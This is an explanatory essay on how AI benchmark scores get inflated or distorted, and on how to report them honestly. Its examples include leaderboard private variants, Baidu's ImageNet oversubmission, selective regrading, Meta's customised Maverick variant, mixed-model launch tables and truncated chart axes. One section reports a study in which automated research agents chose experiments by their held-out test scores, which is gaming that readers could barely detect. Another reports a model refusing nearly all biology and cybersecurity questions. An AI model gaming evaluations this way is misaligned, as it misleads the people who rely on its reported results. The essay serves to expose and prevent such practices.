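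The paper also criticizes how the site distributes data and retires models. It estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than 30% combined. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena questions, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. The researchers also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking because the mix of questions changed afterwards.

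Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to the site:

- publish every score, including those of private variants, and never let a provider withdraw one;
- limit private variants, for example to three at a time per provider;
- retire models from companies and open projects at equal rates;
- choose which models to show according to where more votes would reduce uncertainty most;
- list every model that it has retired.

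Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this, and also that they had not told the site's operators the two copies were identical.

### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (now called Arena) disputed much of the paper. The company said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also noted that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

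The operators objected mainly to the simulation. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". The operators estimate that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

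The two sides' figures for luck are closer than this suggests. Singh and colleagues calculate that each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They multiply this by an approximation, √(2 ln N), to estimate that luck adds 17.7 points to the best score among 50 identical variants. The approximation is too high for only 50 variants. The exact multiplier is 2.25, which gives about 14 points, not far from the operators' figure of 11.

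The larger figures in the paper depend on how much the variants really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's illustrative figure, the best of 27 should lead the average by about 42 points. About 38 of those points would reflect a real difference and would remain however many new votes were collected. The operators are right that this part of the lead isn't a statistical error. But the 20 points are an assumption, and only the site and the companies have the private scores needed to check it.

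A real lead can still mislead readers. The chosen variant is the one Arena's voters liked best, and it may not be the best at other work. Someone who wants a pleasant chatbot can rely on the score, but using it as evidence that Meta builds better models than a rival that submitted only one means comparing the best of 27 variants with a single model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the hidden scores, which he thought would help people judge how good a company is at building useful models.

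The site has since adopted part of the remedy. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that was tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes after release. Once testing of a public model begins, the site will not stop it or withhold the score. But providers may test several variants in private, see the results and withdraw a variant early. Only the site's capacity limits how many variants they can test, and the policy does not require anyone to publish the number.

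Collecting new votes on the winning variant corrects for luck, the clearest source of error, provided the final score is based on those votes and not on the ones that helped the variant win. Publishing the number of variants tested would address much of the remaining problem. Publishing every private score would give readers more information, but it could also discourage companies from testing unfinished models on the site, and its operators would then learn less about those models before release.

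### Baidu's extra submissions

Ten years earlier, a team from the Chinese company Baidu had exploited a similar opportunity in the ImageNet challenge, even though the rules forbade it. Programs in this contest had to recognise what was in photographs. The organisers kept the test answers secret and let each team submit results to their server twice a week.

ImageNet (2015) reported that the Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015. The submission limit would have allowed about 48 over that period. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period.

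The organisers explained that so many submissions could let the team choose the luckiest of many similar programs and use the test results to decide what to develop next. The second advantage lasts longer, because the team's later programs would also have benefited from the secret answers. New votes can correct a lucky score on Arena, but ImageNet had no such correction because its answers stayed the same.

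Any advantage from the extra submissions was small, but so was Baidu's lead. Netimperative reported an error rate of 4.58% for Baidu, against 4.8% and 4.94% for its two closest rivals. The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to enter for 12 months. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu at first called the extra submissions an honest mistake, but it later dismissed the team's lead scientist. According to AIwire (2015), Baidu's inquiry had found that a team leader told junior engineers to exceed the submission limit.

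The organisers could easily prove from the server's records that the submission limit had been broken. Showing how much of the 4.58% was due to selection would have been much harder, and they did not need to. A submission limit is useful for this reason, although a determined team can evade it with extra accounts.

### AI systems that choose which experiment to report

Selection can also happen without any person deciding on it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that plan and run machine-learning experiments and write papers about the results. Each system tries several experiments and uses an AI model to score or compare them and select which to pursue.

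Researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between methods, and keep the third (the test set) for a final check. If they choose a method by its test score, that score is no longer a fair check.

The researchers gave each system sets of five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The table shows how often each system chose the best and worst experiments, as judged by training and validation results, in 200 trials under each condition.

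| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. A human researcher might also hesitate over a method that did well in validation and badly on the test, since the mismatch could indicate a bug. The right response would be to look for the bug, because publishing a different method for its higher test score would not fix it. The systems and their models date from 2025, so these percentages may not apply to newer ones.

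A reader would have had little chance of noticing this kind of selection. When Luo and colleagues asked another AI model to detect it from the finished papers alone, the model was right 53.5% of the time, which is close to chance. With the logs and code, it was right 70% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the projects that had no such problem. Because this selection is easier to prevent than to detect, an AI lab that lets agents run its evaluations should keep the final test scores away from whatever software chooses between candidates.

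### A proposed line for repeats

A lab may rerun attempts that a documented fault has spoiled, as long as it reruns all attempts with the same fault, including any that passed. The new result replaces the old one whether it is better or worse. The lab doesn't need to mention the rerun beside the score, but the raw record should include both attempts and the reason for the rerun.

For ordinary repeats, the lab should choose the number of runs in advance, average all the results and state the number of runs beside the score, as in "70.0%, average of 5 runs". A single run is acceptable if the lab labels it as one. If the lab adds runs after seeing the first results, it should say so.

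When a system gets several attempts, the label should show how many it got and how the answer was chosen, for example "any of 5 passes the hidden tests" or "most common of 64 answers". All models compared should get the same number of attempts, and the table should also give their single-attempt scores. If only a single-attempt score is available for a rival, the lab should compare it with its own single-attempt score.

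A lab may use a benchmark to choose between candidates, but it should publish the chosen candidate's score from new runs, and from new tasks if it can get them. It should also state how many candidates it compared. Reporting the best of several results as a model's ordinary score is unacceptable. If the lab shows the best result, it should print the average beside it, as in "best of 5 runs: 71.4%; average: 70.0%".

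Under the proposal, a lab would report only how many candidates' scores on the published benchmark it saw before choosing a model. It would not have to report the total number of versions it tested. Developers may object to disclosing that total on the grounds that they test hundreds of unfinished versions, and that the number would be meaningless to readers and useful to competitors. A lab that chooses using a separate internal test would have no candidates to count, which gives it a reason to choose that way.

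Cost is a harder objection, because a long agent benchmark can be too expensive to run twice. In that case the lab can publish the winning score with the number of candidates and a warning that the score is probably too high. If the lab knows the standard deviation between runs, it can also estimate how much of the lead is luck. For example, with five equally good candidates and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, luck alone should give the winner an average lead of more than one point over an equally good rival that ran the test once.

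## Regrading answers and adjusting scores

A score can change after the last run has finished, because the lab can mark the same answers again. A program first finds the model's final answer in its response, a step called extraction, and compares it with the answer key. If a right answer can take many forms, an AI model or a person may judge it instead. The lab then averages the marks and may combine averages from several benchmarks into a weighted index.

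Each step can go wrong. The simplest extraction programs look for a fixed pattern of words and can miss a correct answer that is phrased unusually. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other firms' models, uses pattern matching for some multiple-choice tests and a panel of three AI judges for some open questions.

A program that compares answers with a key can also mark a correct answer wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the tension in a rope around three balls. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the benchmark's program gave the answer no credit.

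Sometimes the key is wrong. In another of their examples, the key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, and the right answer was 2 − √2. In coding benchmarks, the tests serve as the key. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test from SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write a function that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The number 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the function should return "true", but the test required "false". The benchmark had copied that answer from the original version of the software, in which the developers had got this function wrong.

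Human judges also make mistakes, or at least disagree. In a study by Ansari and colleagues, two physics PhD students reviewed each of 196 rejected answers. In 56 cases (29%), they disagreed about whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault, and a third review settled these cases.

### Checking only the failures

Suppose a grader marks 350 of a model's 500 answers correct, for a score of 70.0%, but 15 of the 150 failures should have passed and 14 of the 350 passes should have failed. The corrected score depends on which answers the lab reviews, even if its reviewers make no mistakes.

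| Answers reviewed | Passes after correction | Score | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 70.0% | 29 |
| Only the failures | 365 | 73.0% | 14 |
| Only the passes | 336 | 67.2% | 15 |
| All | 351 | 70.2% | 0 |

Reviewing only the failures removes more than half of the grading errors but makes the score less accurate. The original score was 0.2 points too low, because the correct answers marked wrong and the wrong answers marked correct almost cancelled out. The new score is 2.8 points too high. A lab could defend each of its 15 changes to an outside expert and still publish a misleading score.

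Selective regrading can also bias scores downward. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software project maintainers reviewed code written by AI models. METR sent them only the code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests and counted the rest as failures without a review. This could only lower the models' scores. METR stated the assumption and called it fairly reasonable, so readers at least know which way the result may be wrong.

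Reviewing every pass may be impractical, but a random sample can show whether there is a problem. If reviewers check 100 of the 350 passes and find four that should be fails, the best estimate for all 350 is 14. The true number could plausibly be between about 4 and 35, which would put the corrected score between 66% and 72%. This range is too wide to justify reporting a corrected score of 70.2%, but all of it is below the original 73.0%, so the original score is too high.

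### Were all the models regraded?

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved several problems that it at first seemed to have got wrong. The researchers consulted the experts who had supplied these problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, the researchers also found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, and they widened the answer key to accept the choices the agents had made.

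The paper describes one grading key for all five agents, so the other four could benefit from the same corrections. It does not say whether anyone rechecked the answers that had matched the old key, some of which could have been wrong answers that matched errors in the key. The risk is small here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, and an agent and an expert would rarely reach the same wrong number independently. However, some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers were not always independent of AI. Wrong answers would match a wrong key much more often in a multiple-choice test.

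An earlier case is harder to interpret. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A" on two multiple-choice tests, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). On the company's index, Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, while its sister model Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. If the index's seven tests counted equally, Scout must have gained an average of about 25 points on the two affected tests, which suggests that its low scores there were largely due to how it phrased its answers.

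That was a good reason to change the rule, although the old one might suit someone whose software can read answers in only one format. But The Decoder gives new scores only for the Llama models and does not report whether Artificial Analysis regraded the others. If another company's model had lost marks in the same way and kept its old score, the correction would have made some comparisons fairer but given the Llama models an unfair advantage over that model.

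Ansari and colleagues regraded on a much larger scale. On four physics benchmarks, they reviewed the 250 questions on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had failed. They blamed the question or its answer key in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 12. They did not review the 252 questions it had passed. They then dropped the faulty questions and tested several companies' models on the rest, using the same judge for every model.

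Every model therefore faced the same corrected test, but the choice of which questions to review had depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the reviewers removed 86 of 202 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed 104 of the remaining 116 at least once. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47.0% to 75.7%. The gap between them grew from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better, because a faulty question that only Claude Fable 5 had failed would still be in the test.

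The main finding, that these benchmarks understated what the models could do, doesn't depend on this shortcut. Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and similar materials. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and Fable's from 53.5% to 85.2%. This time the gap between the two models shrank, from 7.5 points to 2.0.

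### Errors in both directions

Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, audited SWE-bench Pro and reported that the tests produced 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) gives slightly different figures, 8.5% and 24%, and describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An AI judge then decided whether each solution worked. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% false positives and 1.1% false negatives.

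Datacurve had an interest in this result, and its AI judge can make mistakes too. The effective sample is also smaller than 900 attempts per benchmark, because one overly strict test can reject many correct solutions to the same task. But the method's great advantage is that the judge examined both passes and failures.

It is tempting to use such rates to correct a published score. If a model really solves a share t of the tasks, the tests should pass:

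s = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

A model that really solves 70% of the tasks would score about 56%, and one that solves 10% would score about 15%, so the same tests can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's. Solving the formula for t gives t = (s − 0.085)/0.675. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%, for which the formula gives a true solve rate of 106%.

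The rates evidently differ between models. A model that has memorised the function names a strict test expects, for example, will have fewer correct solutions rejected. Datacurve's averages are a good reason to distrust small differences between scores on SWE-bench Pro, but a lab can't use them to work out what its own score should have been. That requires regrading the model's own answers.

OpenAI's audit also looked for both kinds of fault, unlike its earlier study of SWE-bench Verified, which started from a model's failures. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) dates the audit to July 8. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete work could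 pass. OpenAI's AI-assisted review put that figure at 4.1%. An evaluator who relied on the AI-assisted review alone could have missed many undeserved passes.

### Changing the judge, the weights or the metric

Applying a new extraction rule to every saved answer is like adjusting the contrast of a whole image, while changing one mark by hand is like darkening a single band in it. Correcting one entry in the answer key falls in between, because it affects every model's answer to a single question. All three changes can be legitimate, because a mark, unlike a band, can be proven wrong.

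The evidence for changing the judge is usually weaker than the evidence for correcting an answer key. Suppose a lab tries five AI judges on the same answers and gets scores of 69%, 70%, 70%, 71% and 73%. If it picks the last judge because of the score, it has done much the same as publishing the best of five runs. It should instead compare the judges' marks with people's marks on a separate set of answers. Counting the disagreements isn't enough, as the earlier table shows, so the lab also has to check whether a judge's mistakes mostly raise or lower scores.

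Upgrading a judge can be reasonable even when it raises scores. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade answers for its index. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. The company changed the index's version number to 4.1.1, a sign that the new scores should not be compared with older ones. It still uses GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4.1 may make more mistakes than a newer judge would, but keeping it means that scores from different years remain comparable.

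Weights are different because they have no correct values to discover. In the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) described on June 16, three tests of practical work made up half of the total: GDPval-AA (20%), Terminal-Bench (16%) and a banking test (14%). If one model leads another by ten points on each of these tests and trails by ten on everything else, the two models tie. The first model would lead by a point if the three tests made up 55% of the index, and trail by a point if they made up 45%. Neither weighting would be an error, and someone who knew the scores could choose the weights that made a particular model win.

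A change of weights can still have a good reason. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with private questions, to make the index harder to game, and dropped a science test on which models had reached the ceiling. Both reasons make sense whichever company gains, although the firm already knew many of the scores when it made the changes. By November, the index had reached version 5.0, which gave four categories 25% each. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026), a page in a gallery of AI models, lists a model's version 5.0 score as missing if it has none, instead of carrying over a score from an older version.

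The choice of metric can also make a correction look larger. PHYBench, the benchmark with the rope question, reports one score that gives partial credit and another that counts only perfect matches. Ansari and colleagues used the second because partial credit can hide the rejection of a correct answer. That choice was sensible for finding grading errors, but it also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a low starting score of 26.5%, which made the rise to 90.2% look larger than it would have with partial credit.

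### A proposed line for regrading

A lab may correct a mark, an answer key or an extraction rule if someone who did not know which model gave the answer could confirm the error. It must then apply the correction to the saved answers of every model in the comparison. Reviewers should check passes as well as failures, without seeing the original marks. If the lab can check only a sample of the passes, it should publish the original score with an estimate of how many passes and failures were marked wrongly.

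A lab doesn't need to note a correction it made before anyone saw the scores. If it regraded the answers later, it should say so beside the number, and also give the original score if the change affects a ranking or another conclusion readers are likely to draw. For example, it could write "70.2% after review of all 500 answers; originally 70.0%". The raw record should keep both sets of marks and the reason for each change.

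The lab should choose its judge, weights and metric before it sees the results. If it changes one of them later, it should recalculate every model's score, explain why, and show the old and new results together. It is unacceptable to choose a judge, weights or a metric because they favour a particular model, or to present a score as corrected after reviewing only the answers that one model got wrong.

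A lab often has only a rival model's percentage score, so it can't regrade the rival's answers. The rival's score may contain the same kind of error as the lab's own, and correcting only one of them would give the lab an unearned advantage. The lab should use its original score in the comparison, even though it knows some of the marks are wrong, and report the corrected score separately. Alternatively, it can run the test on the rival model to obtain the answers and regrade them too.

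The rule on weights is harder to follow for a company that maintains a public index, since it always knows the current rankings. It can reduce the problem by announcing new weights before the next models arrive, but models already in the index will still change rank. The company should therefore publish the score for each test, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

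## Building the comparison: models, tests, rivals and charts

The scores in a launch table usually come from several experiments, even though the table looks like the result of one. In the technical documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Terminal-Bench row compares models from three companies. Anthropic ran its own models in a harness called mini-SWE-agent, while the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came from those companies' own command-line tools. Anthropic marked the difference by printing those tools' names in the cells, much as a biologist has to draw a line between gel lanes from different places.

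A reader can see that join and allow for it, but will find it harder to notice that the test used a different version of the model or that the lab left out a strong rival.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In an announcement that Willison reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of Meta's generative AI group, praised its performance for the price, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena ran Chatbot Arena, where a model's Elo rating was based on its wins and losses. The Verge reported that the score put Maverick in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

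Meta's second-place model was a different version from the one people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta described the tested version as optimised for conversation. Its name on the site was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The variant's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the variant dropped from second place to fifth. The site also tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

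The fall of 30 places may make the difference look larger than it was. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because it had come second got a different model from the one that had earned the score.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the variant to appeal to human voters. The site changed its policies as a result. In Meta's defence, heise online points out that the site did not forbid customised models and that the variant's name included the word "Experimental". But it also reports that Meta did not tell readers that the result did not apply to the free model. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions, which fits the 27 private variants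 that outside researchers later traced to the company.

Al-Dahle denied a separate accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said the uneven quality users had noticed came from online services that were still adjusting their software. Neither statement explains why Meta submitted one version for testing and released another.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reported. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun did not run the group that built Llama 4 and was leaving to start his own company, so he was not a neutral witness. His remark supports the complaint about variants but does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial about test questions.

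An invented example shows what a lab can gain by using different models for different benchmarks.

| | Chat test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 80 | 60 |
| Variant B | 65 | 75 |
| What the lab prints | 80 | 75 |
| Rival | 75 | 70 |

The rival beats each variant on one of the two tests, but the published comparison shows it losing on both. Nobody can obtain a model that gets both of the scores the lab published.

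The Maverick case also shows a weakness in the rule that a lab should disclose such steps beside the number. Al-Dahle mentioned an "experimental chat version" beside the score, but a reader could take this to mean an early release of the same model, or a setting that users could switch on. The disclosure should have stated the practical consequence, for example "we have not released this version".

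### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one column

Anthropic disclosed much more than Meta when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but its launch table also mixed two versions. The two shared a column that showed the higher of their scores, according to Brandrums, a business guide to the model. Asterisks marked the rows where Fable 5 did worse, and the scores in those rows were for Mythos 5, which only approved users could get.

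The technical documentation gives Mythos 5 and Fable 5 separate columns. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 switched to Claude Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. The choice of score makes a large difference to the comparison.

| Compared with | Lead using Mythos 5's score | Lead using Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (83.4%) | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |
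| Claude Opus 4.8 (82.7%) | 5.3 points | 1.6 points |

The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller than that.

The average also doesn't show how much the switch mattered when it happened. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the attempts it finished alone, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the other 20.9%, where the success rate must have been about 18 points lower (3.7 / 0.209). A customer whose work often triggers the safeguards would notice a much bigger difference than the two scores suggest.

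Even with separate columns for the two models, the documentation's summary table did not give Fable 5's buyers everything they needed. Of its 26 rows, counting subtests separately, four give scores for both models, seven for Fable 5 only, and 15 for Mythos 5 only. On the legal benchmark, Mythos 5's 16.9% is for the public tasks and Fable 5's 13.3% is for a private set, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the safeguards.

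There is a reasonable case for giving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a shared column. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch, and that in those sessions the two models performed effectively the same. Mythos 5's score was therefore a good guide to Fable 5's performance for most customers. But the 95% figure is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how well the score serves a biologist. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

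### How outside testers scored the switch

Independent testers had to decide how to handle the flagged requests. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered these requests automatically, and testers using the Claude Code harness could see the change of model only in a separate log entry. Most testers used the programming interface, where the model refused flagged requests unless the tester chose to send them to Opus 4.8.

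Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as Fable 5's. About 8% of the tasks in its index involved a switch, and the combined score of 64.9 was the highest of any model. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported results with and without the switched tasks. On the tasks Fable 5 had finished alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the switched tasks included, they passed 22.0% and 24.0%. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to protect its private questions.

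Vals AI published the most informative pair of scores. It first let Opus 4.8 retry the questions that Fable 5 refused, then recalculated the scores counting every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the original GPQA Diamond score.

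Each treatment suits a different reader. Someone who uses Anthropic's apps will get the older model's answers, so they need the combined score. A programmer who has not set up the retry will get refusals, so they need the score that counts refusals as failures. A government that wants to know what the underlying model could do if someone removed its safeguards needs Mythos 5's score. A table can include all three scores in separate, labelled columns.

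### Leaving out tests

A lab can also shape a comparison by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a lab tests its model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and chance alone decides which one wins each. The lab's model has an 87% chance of winning at least eight, so the lab can usually fill an eight-row table with genuine results that all favor its model.

Labs also have good reasons to drop tests. Anthropic plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond because it considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, so the reason is sound for that model. But Vals AI found that Fable 5's safeguards had a large effect on the same test, so dropping it would deprive readers of a useful warning about the public version.

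Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of its results for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The documentation clearly explains that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards block this kind of task. It would also be useful to enter "blocked by safeguards" in the results table, since customers with similar work need to know this.

Contamination can also be a good reason for an omission. In July 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before its merger with SpaceX. The two companies had trained the model together, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. Cursor also runs a coding benchmark, CursorBench, which Anthropic had cited as an independent measurement a month before the launch. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%.

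Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* left out the model's CursorBench score. In a footnote, Cursor explained that Grok 4.5 had an advantage because an earlier copy of Cursor's code had accidentally entered the training data, though the company did not know how large the effect was. It said it had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, gave Cursor credit for the disclosure but wrote that the model had "aced" the benchmark and memorised the answers. The footnote doesn't go that far. A model that has seen a company's code may know its way around the files without having seen the solution to any task.

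Cursor's decision to leave out Grok 4.5's score was acceptable because the footnote gave a reason that readers could assess. Cursor could have disclosed more by printing the score as an upper limit. If Grok 4.5 had trailed Fable 5 even with an unfair advantage, readers could have concluded that it was the weaker model on those tasks, and leaving the score out would have hidden a loss. If it had led, readers would have learned very little from the score.

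The correction also had to appear on every page that reported the results. Cursor's product page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* still listed CursorBench among the results in a caption, and its text did not mention the contamination. When Cursor later launched Grok 4.7, it reported 48.6% on a newer version of the benchmark, CursorBench 4.1, so that figure should not be compared with Fable 5's 72.9% from June.

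### Leaving out rivals, or testing them badly

A claim to be the best depends on which rivals the lab included. When Mistral AI launched OCR 4, a model that extracts text from scanned documents, its list of highlights included "the top overall score on OlmOCRBench (85.20)". Further down the page, Mistral described this as the top score "amongst the models we tested". If a system that Mistral had not tested scored 86, only the second statement would be true, but people are likely to repeat the first because it is shorter.

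Mistral produced all its rivals' scores itself, and said so. A team that does this, rather than copying published scores, can give every system the same documents and settings. But the team usually knows its own system best, and if it tries more prompts on that system than on equally good rivals, luck alone will tend to put that system ahead.

Mistral also examined the answers that OlmOCRBench and another benchmark had marked wrong. It found that most had been marked wrong because of faults in the scoring, such as a misspelt name in the answer key, and that the benchmarks penalised correct output more often than they rewarded incorrect output. The first finding may well be right, but the second is weaker because Mistral reviewed only rejected answers. Mistral removed headers and footers from its own output before scoring, but did not say whether it did the same to its rivals' output.

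To its credit, Mistral called the benchmark results "directional" and advised customers to test their own documents. It also hired independent annotators to compare outputs on more than 600 documents without knowing which system produced each output. They preferred OCR 4 in 72% of cases on average. That result is better evidence for a buyer than a narrow lead on a benchmark with known faults, although Mistral chose the rivals and the documents.

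The best check on a rerun is someone else's score for the same model. Anthropic's documentation gives three scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. The benchmark's maintainer got 81% with the mini-SWE-agent harness, Anthropic got 83% with the same harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's tool. Anthropic put the highest of the three in its table, which was the least flattering choice for its own models. With the maintainer's score, Fable 5's lead would have been 3.3 points instead of 0.9.

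Copied scores can go out of date even when nobody has made a mistake. Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent because its previous harness timed out 2.7 times as often at one setting, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% in the new harness. A month later, handyai's comparison for the launch of Grok 4.5 listed an older score of 78.9% for Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5, at 83.3%, therefore appears to lead by 4.4 points, but its lead is 0.6 points when the newer Opus score is used.

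A difference between two published scores doesn't always come from the harness, though. Grok 4.5 scored 62% on version 1.0 of the coding benchmark DeepSWE in a test run by its developer, and 53% on version 1.1 in a neutral harness. Handyai cited this nine-point drop as one reason the company had lost the benefit of the doubt about every chart it published. But the benchmark version changed along with the harness, so the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed. Fable 5's 70%, also on version 1.1, is the fairer comparison with Grok 4.5's 53%.

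### Drawing the results

A chart can distort a comparison even when every number is correct. Suppose two models score 80 and 82. In a bar chart, readers judge the scores by the lengths of the bars, which depend on where the axis begins.

| Axis begins at | Length for 80 | Length for 82 | Second bar looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 82 | 1.03 times as long |
| 70 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times as long |
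| 78 | 2 | 4 | twice as long |
| 79 | 1 | 3 | three times as long |

If the scores come from single runs on 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the first score is roughly 76.5 to 83.5. The chart that begins at 78 makes the lead look impressive, but it would cut off the lower end of this interval.

Starting the axis at zero can hide a real difference, however. Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so their bars would look similar. But Fable 5 failed fewer than half as many tasks (5.0% against 11.4%), which matters to someone who has to repair the failures. A lab can show this by plotting the failure rates from zero. It can also plot the scores as dots with error bars on an axis that starts above zero, because readers judge dots by position rather than length.

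Some scales have no meaningful zero. On GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings to compare models on office work, Fable 5 had 1,932 points and Opus 4.8 had 1,890. Bars starting at zero would look almost the same length, while bars starting at 1,880 would make Fable 5 look five times as good. The lead is easier to understand as a win rate than from either chart. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 42 points means winning 1 / (1 + 10^(−42/400)), or about 56%, of direct comparisons.

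A logarithmic axis changes the relative distances between values, as a gamma adjustment does in an image. Anthropic's charts of the coding benchmark FrontierCode use one for the number of tokens a model writes per task. An increase from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens takes up as much space as one from 1,000 to 10,000, although it adds ten times as many tokens. The scale is useful when models' token counts differ so widely, and Anthropic identified it as logarithmic in the captions.

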